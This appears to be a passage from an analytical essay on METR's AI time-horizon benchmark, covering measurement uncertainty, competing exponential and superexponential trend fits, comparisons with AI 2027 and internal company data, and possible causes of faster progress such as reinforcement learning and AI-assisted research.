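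| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 h | 2–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 h | 2.8–12 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h |

The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours in roughly a year means a doubling every 3.3 months. The doubling time would be five months if the true horizon was 5.3 hours, and two months if it was 66 hours. Even a doubling every five months is faster than the original trend, but the range is consistent with either exponential or faster-than-exponential growth.

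The margin is so wide because the test had few tasks left that were too hard for the model. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The few tasks it still failed determine where the fitted curve falls to 50%. METR warned about readings above 16 hours three months later, alongside the result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

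Sparse data had already caused problems with shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the benchmark, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The critique argues against drawing large conclusions about AI timelines, or about which companies are ahead, from just 14 samples.

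More long tasks would help, but they take a lot of work to produce. One participant in the discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that several researcher-years went into the incomplete human timings for two of METR's task collections, and expects the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially with task length. Results on longer tasks would also be less meaningful, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained.

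### Four trends that fit equally well

Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tested how well the measurements determine the shape of the trend. Using the Time Horizon 1.1 data up to GPT-5.2, it included the growth of ability over time in its item-response model, rather than calculating each AI model's horizon and then fitting a line to the results.

This analysis measures ability on a logarithmic scale, so a linear rise in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic rise means superexponential growth. The analysis also considers a power law and an S-shaped curve that levels off. A power law can bend upwards or downwards depending on its exponent, and here the fitted curve bends upwards.

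Moss scored each trend by how well it predicted results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, and the trends' predicted probabilities matched the observed success rates almost equally well. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years under three of the trends. Moss took the 125-year threshold from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, meaning that the date has a 95% probability of falling within them if the trend is right.

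| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth) | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |

The S-shaped trend almost never reaches either threshold. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. Moss started with an assumed range of possible dates, and METR's data hardly changed that range, so the data contain almost no information about whether or when such a date will come. The credible intervals are too narrow because Moss treated the human completion times as exact.

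A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the more sharply curved trends would probably fit the early models badly. He guessed that the exponential or a slightly superexponential power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models, and the scores were even closer together, within about three points. But the longer record had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss considered two straight segments a natural option but did not fit them, so the analysis leaves out what may be the best fit.

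The November result allows a rough check of Moss's linear trend, which doubles the horizon every 4.3 months (between 3.7 and 5.1). The trend's dates make sense only if a month means all of its roughly 730 hours, not just the 167 working hours. Counting back from the one-month horizon in September 2028 gives about 21 hours in November 2026. The November result of a work week, or 40 hours, is nearly one doubling higher. This weakly favors the faster trends, but an error of one doubling is common for a single model, and METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

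### Why the slope is firmer than the height

In a reanalysis published at the end of November 2026, ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although individual horizons could change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

The two findings are compatible because the horizons are plotted on a logarithmic scale. If every recorded time is too short by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too, and correcting the error moves the whole line up without changing its slope. A constant bias therefore affects estimates of what an agent can do today but not estimates of how fast agents are improving.

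A bias that changes with task length would change the slope of METR's trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test one such bias, that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. Those people would finish sooner, making the recorded times for long tasks too short relative to those for easy tasks. If a tenfold increase in recorded length really corresponded to a fifteenfold increase for the same worker, the true doubling time would be 15% shorter than the measured one. If the mismatch also grew with length, the true trend could curve upward even though METR's chart showed a straight line.

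Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, and this has a similar effect. Models crossed that range mainly in 2024, so it could have made progress look too fast that year. It can't explain why the pace stayed high in 2025, when the leading models were already past it.

The trend also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that 80% horizons seemed to stall after GPT-4, rise quickly until o3 and then return to slower growth. The 80% horizon went from 20 minutes for o3 to 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every five and a half months, while the 50% horizon doubled in less than four months. One commenter reported that some METR staff thought noise had inflated the 50% horizons of Opus 4.6 and other recent models. By contrast, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion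 minutes(!)* argues that trends at any fixed success rate understate progress relative to people.

### AI 2027's curve and what happened

AI 2027 included a superexponential projection of 80% time horizons. A commenter in tdo's thread read its chart as projecting a four-hour horizon by the end of 2025, and called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon that August strong evidence against the curve. In the exchange with Moss, the METR researcher put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in November at about 42 minutes, less than a fifth of the projected four hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, reaching four hours from there would take about nine months.

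The comparison is stronger evidence against the dates in AI 2027 than against superexponential growth itself. A superexponential curve that bends upwards later or more gently would also have been below four hours in 2025. The exponential forecasts of the time were too low. In January 2026, Cotra extended the older trend to just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent faster pace was real, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. Within two months, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed more than 100 hours. The work-week time horizon reported in November is about equal to her original 80th percentile and well below her later guess, with a month of the year left.

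In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues more broadly that both AI 2027 and extensions of METR's trend far exceed what agents do in real work. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimated 80% horizon for the best models of 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

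Differences in the tasks could explain much of a gap this large. Naam considers the objection that some tasks given to agents inside a company are impossible. If 15% are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, that alone shortens the 80% horizon about tenfold. The remaining factor of about ten would have to come from something else, such as messier tasks or an inflated estimate from the index.

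Naam found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either projection. Impossible tasks lower the horizon but wouldn't slow its growth much if their share stayed constant. The data cover only four months at one company, but they suggest that the fast doublings on METR's tasks may not carry over to the work that AI companies most want to automate.

### What could have made the trend faster

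The new tasks account for part of the acceleration but not most of it. Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. But the old tasks already showed a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, compared with 196 days overall. *METR Time Horizons* reports that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't depend on METR's choice of tasks, also became about twice as fast in early 2024.

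Better repair of mistakes could produce a real acceleration. When repairs are quick, an agent's horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the share of its errors that it never fixes. To shorten the horizon's doubling time from seven months to 3.6, that share would have to halve about every seven months, on top of whatever drove the older trend. The computer-use agents that Duan and colleagues studied never recovered from 48% of their errors. At that rate of improvement, models released 15 months later should leave about 12% unrepaired. Repeating the count on successive models would test this.

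Reinforcement learning may have taught agents to make these repairs, since it lets a model practise on its own mistakes, so the two explanations overlap. *METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning's contribution was a one-off. If it uses 1% of the computing power in a training run, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total by 83%, and a third multiplies it by five and a half. Developers could therefore expand reinforcement learning very quickly at first, but after that it can grow only as fast as their spending on computing power.

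The evidence that reinforcement learning has sped up progress is mixed. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics is what we would expect if it had. But ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that a large enough scale-up might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, and GPT-5 fell far below that. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and concluded that much larger training runs had not produced a very large jump. A gradual benefit is still possible, and it would look much like the steady, faster trend that METR measured.

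The last candidate is AI that speeds up the research behind the next models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. METR saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

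*METR Time Horizons* predicted that AI would double the speed of companies' internal research only once horizons reached around six months, perhaps in early 2028. If METR's assessment is right, something close to that happened more than a year earlier, when public models had horizons of about a week.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a small piece of direct evidence. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a model-training script. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with one task whose result is easy to measure. Research as a whole speeds up less if it also has to wait for computing power or for experiments to finish.

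Research automation can't explain the whole acceleration. The faster trend began around 2024, when the best agents could handle only tasks of a few minutes, so they could hardly have doubled the pace of research. The public trend also doesn't clearly show a doubling of research pace at Anthropic so far. At twice the pace of 2024 and 2025, time horizons would double every six to eight weeks, not every 3.6 months. The effect may be too recent to appear, or limited to models that Anthropic has not released.

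### What each cause predicts

If the scale-up of reinforcement learning was a one-off, doubling times should return to about seven months. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that this slowdown would begin in 2026 and finish in 2027. The November estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, doesn't show a slowdown yet. If the one-off explanation is right, growth should also have been weakest on work that programs can't grade, and Newsroom America reports that models still lag on tasks that require judgment.

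If AI is speeding up the research that improves it, doubling times should keep shrinking, first at the companies with the strongest internal models. Better error correction would also make time horizons grow faster than exponentially if the share of uncorrected errors halved in less and less time. If that share halved at regular intervals, growth would stay exponential, with a shorter doubling time. If the acceleration comes from the task set, it should disappear when METR runs old and new models on the same tasks.

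The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and shows where four of these paths would lead.

| From November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time returns to 7 months | 130 h | 430 h |
| Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | 400 h | 4,100 h |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 8% less | 530 h | 23,000 h |
| Doubling time halves to 1.8 months | 4,100 h | 410,000 h |

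A year should be enough to detect a return to the old pace or a sudden halving of the doubling time, but not to tell steady growth from gently superexponential growth. Those two paths would give horizons of 400 and 530 hours, a difference well within the error of a single measurement. By November 2028 they would differ more than fivefold, but METR could detect this only if it could still measure horizons of several thousand hours.

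Cotra doubts that the measure will mean much by then. A team can split up a month-long project in a way it can't usefully split an hour of debugging, and a project of many years nearly always consists of shorter ones. If all long work could be divided this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, and measured horizons would rise sharply even if individual agents became no more reliable. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who can't see the whole might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so she expects it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.
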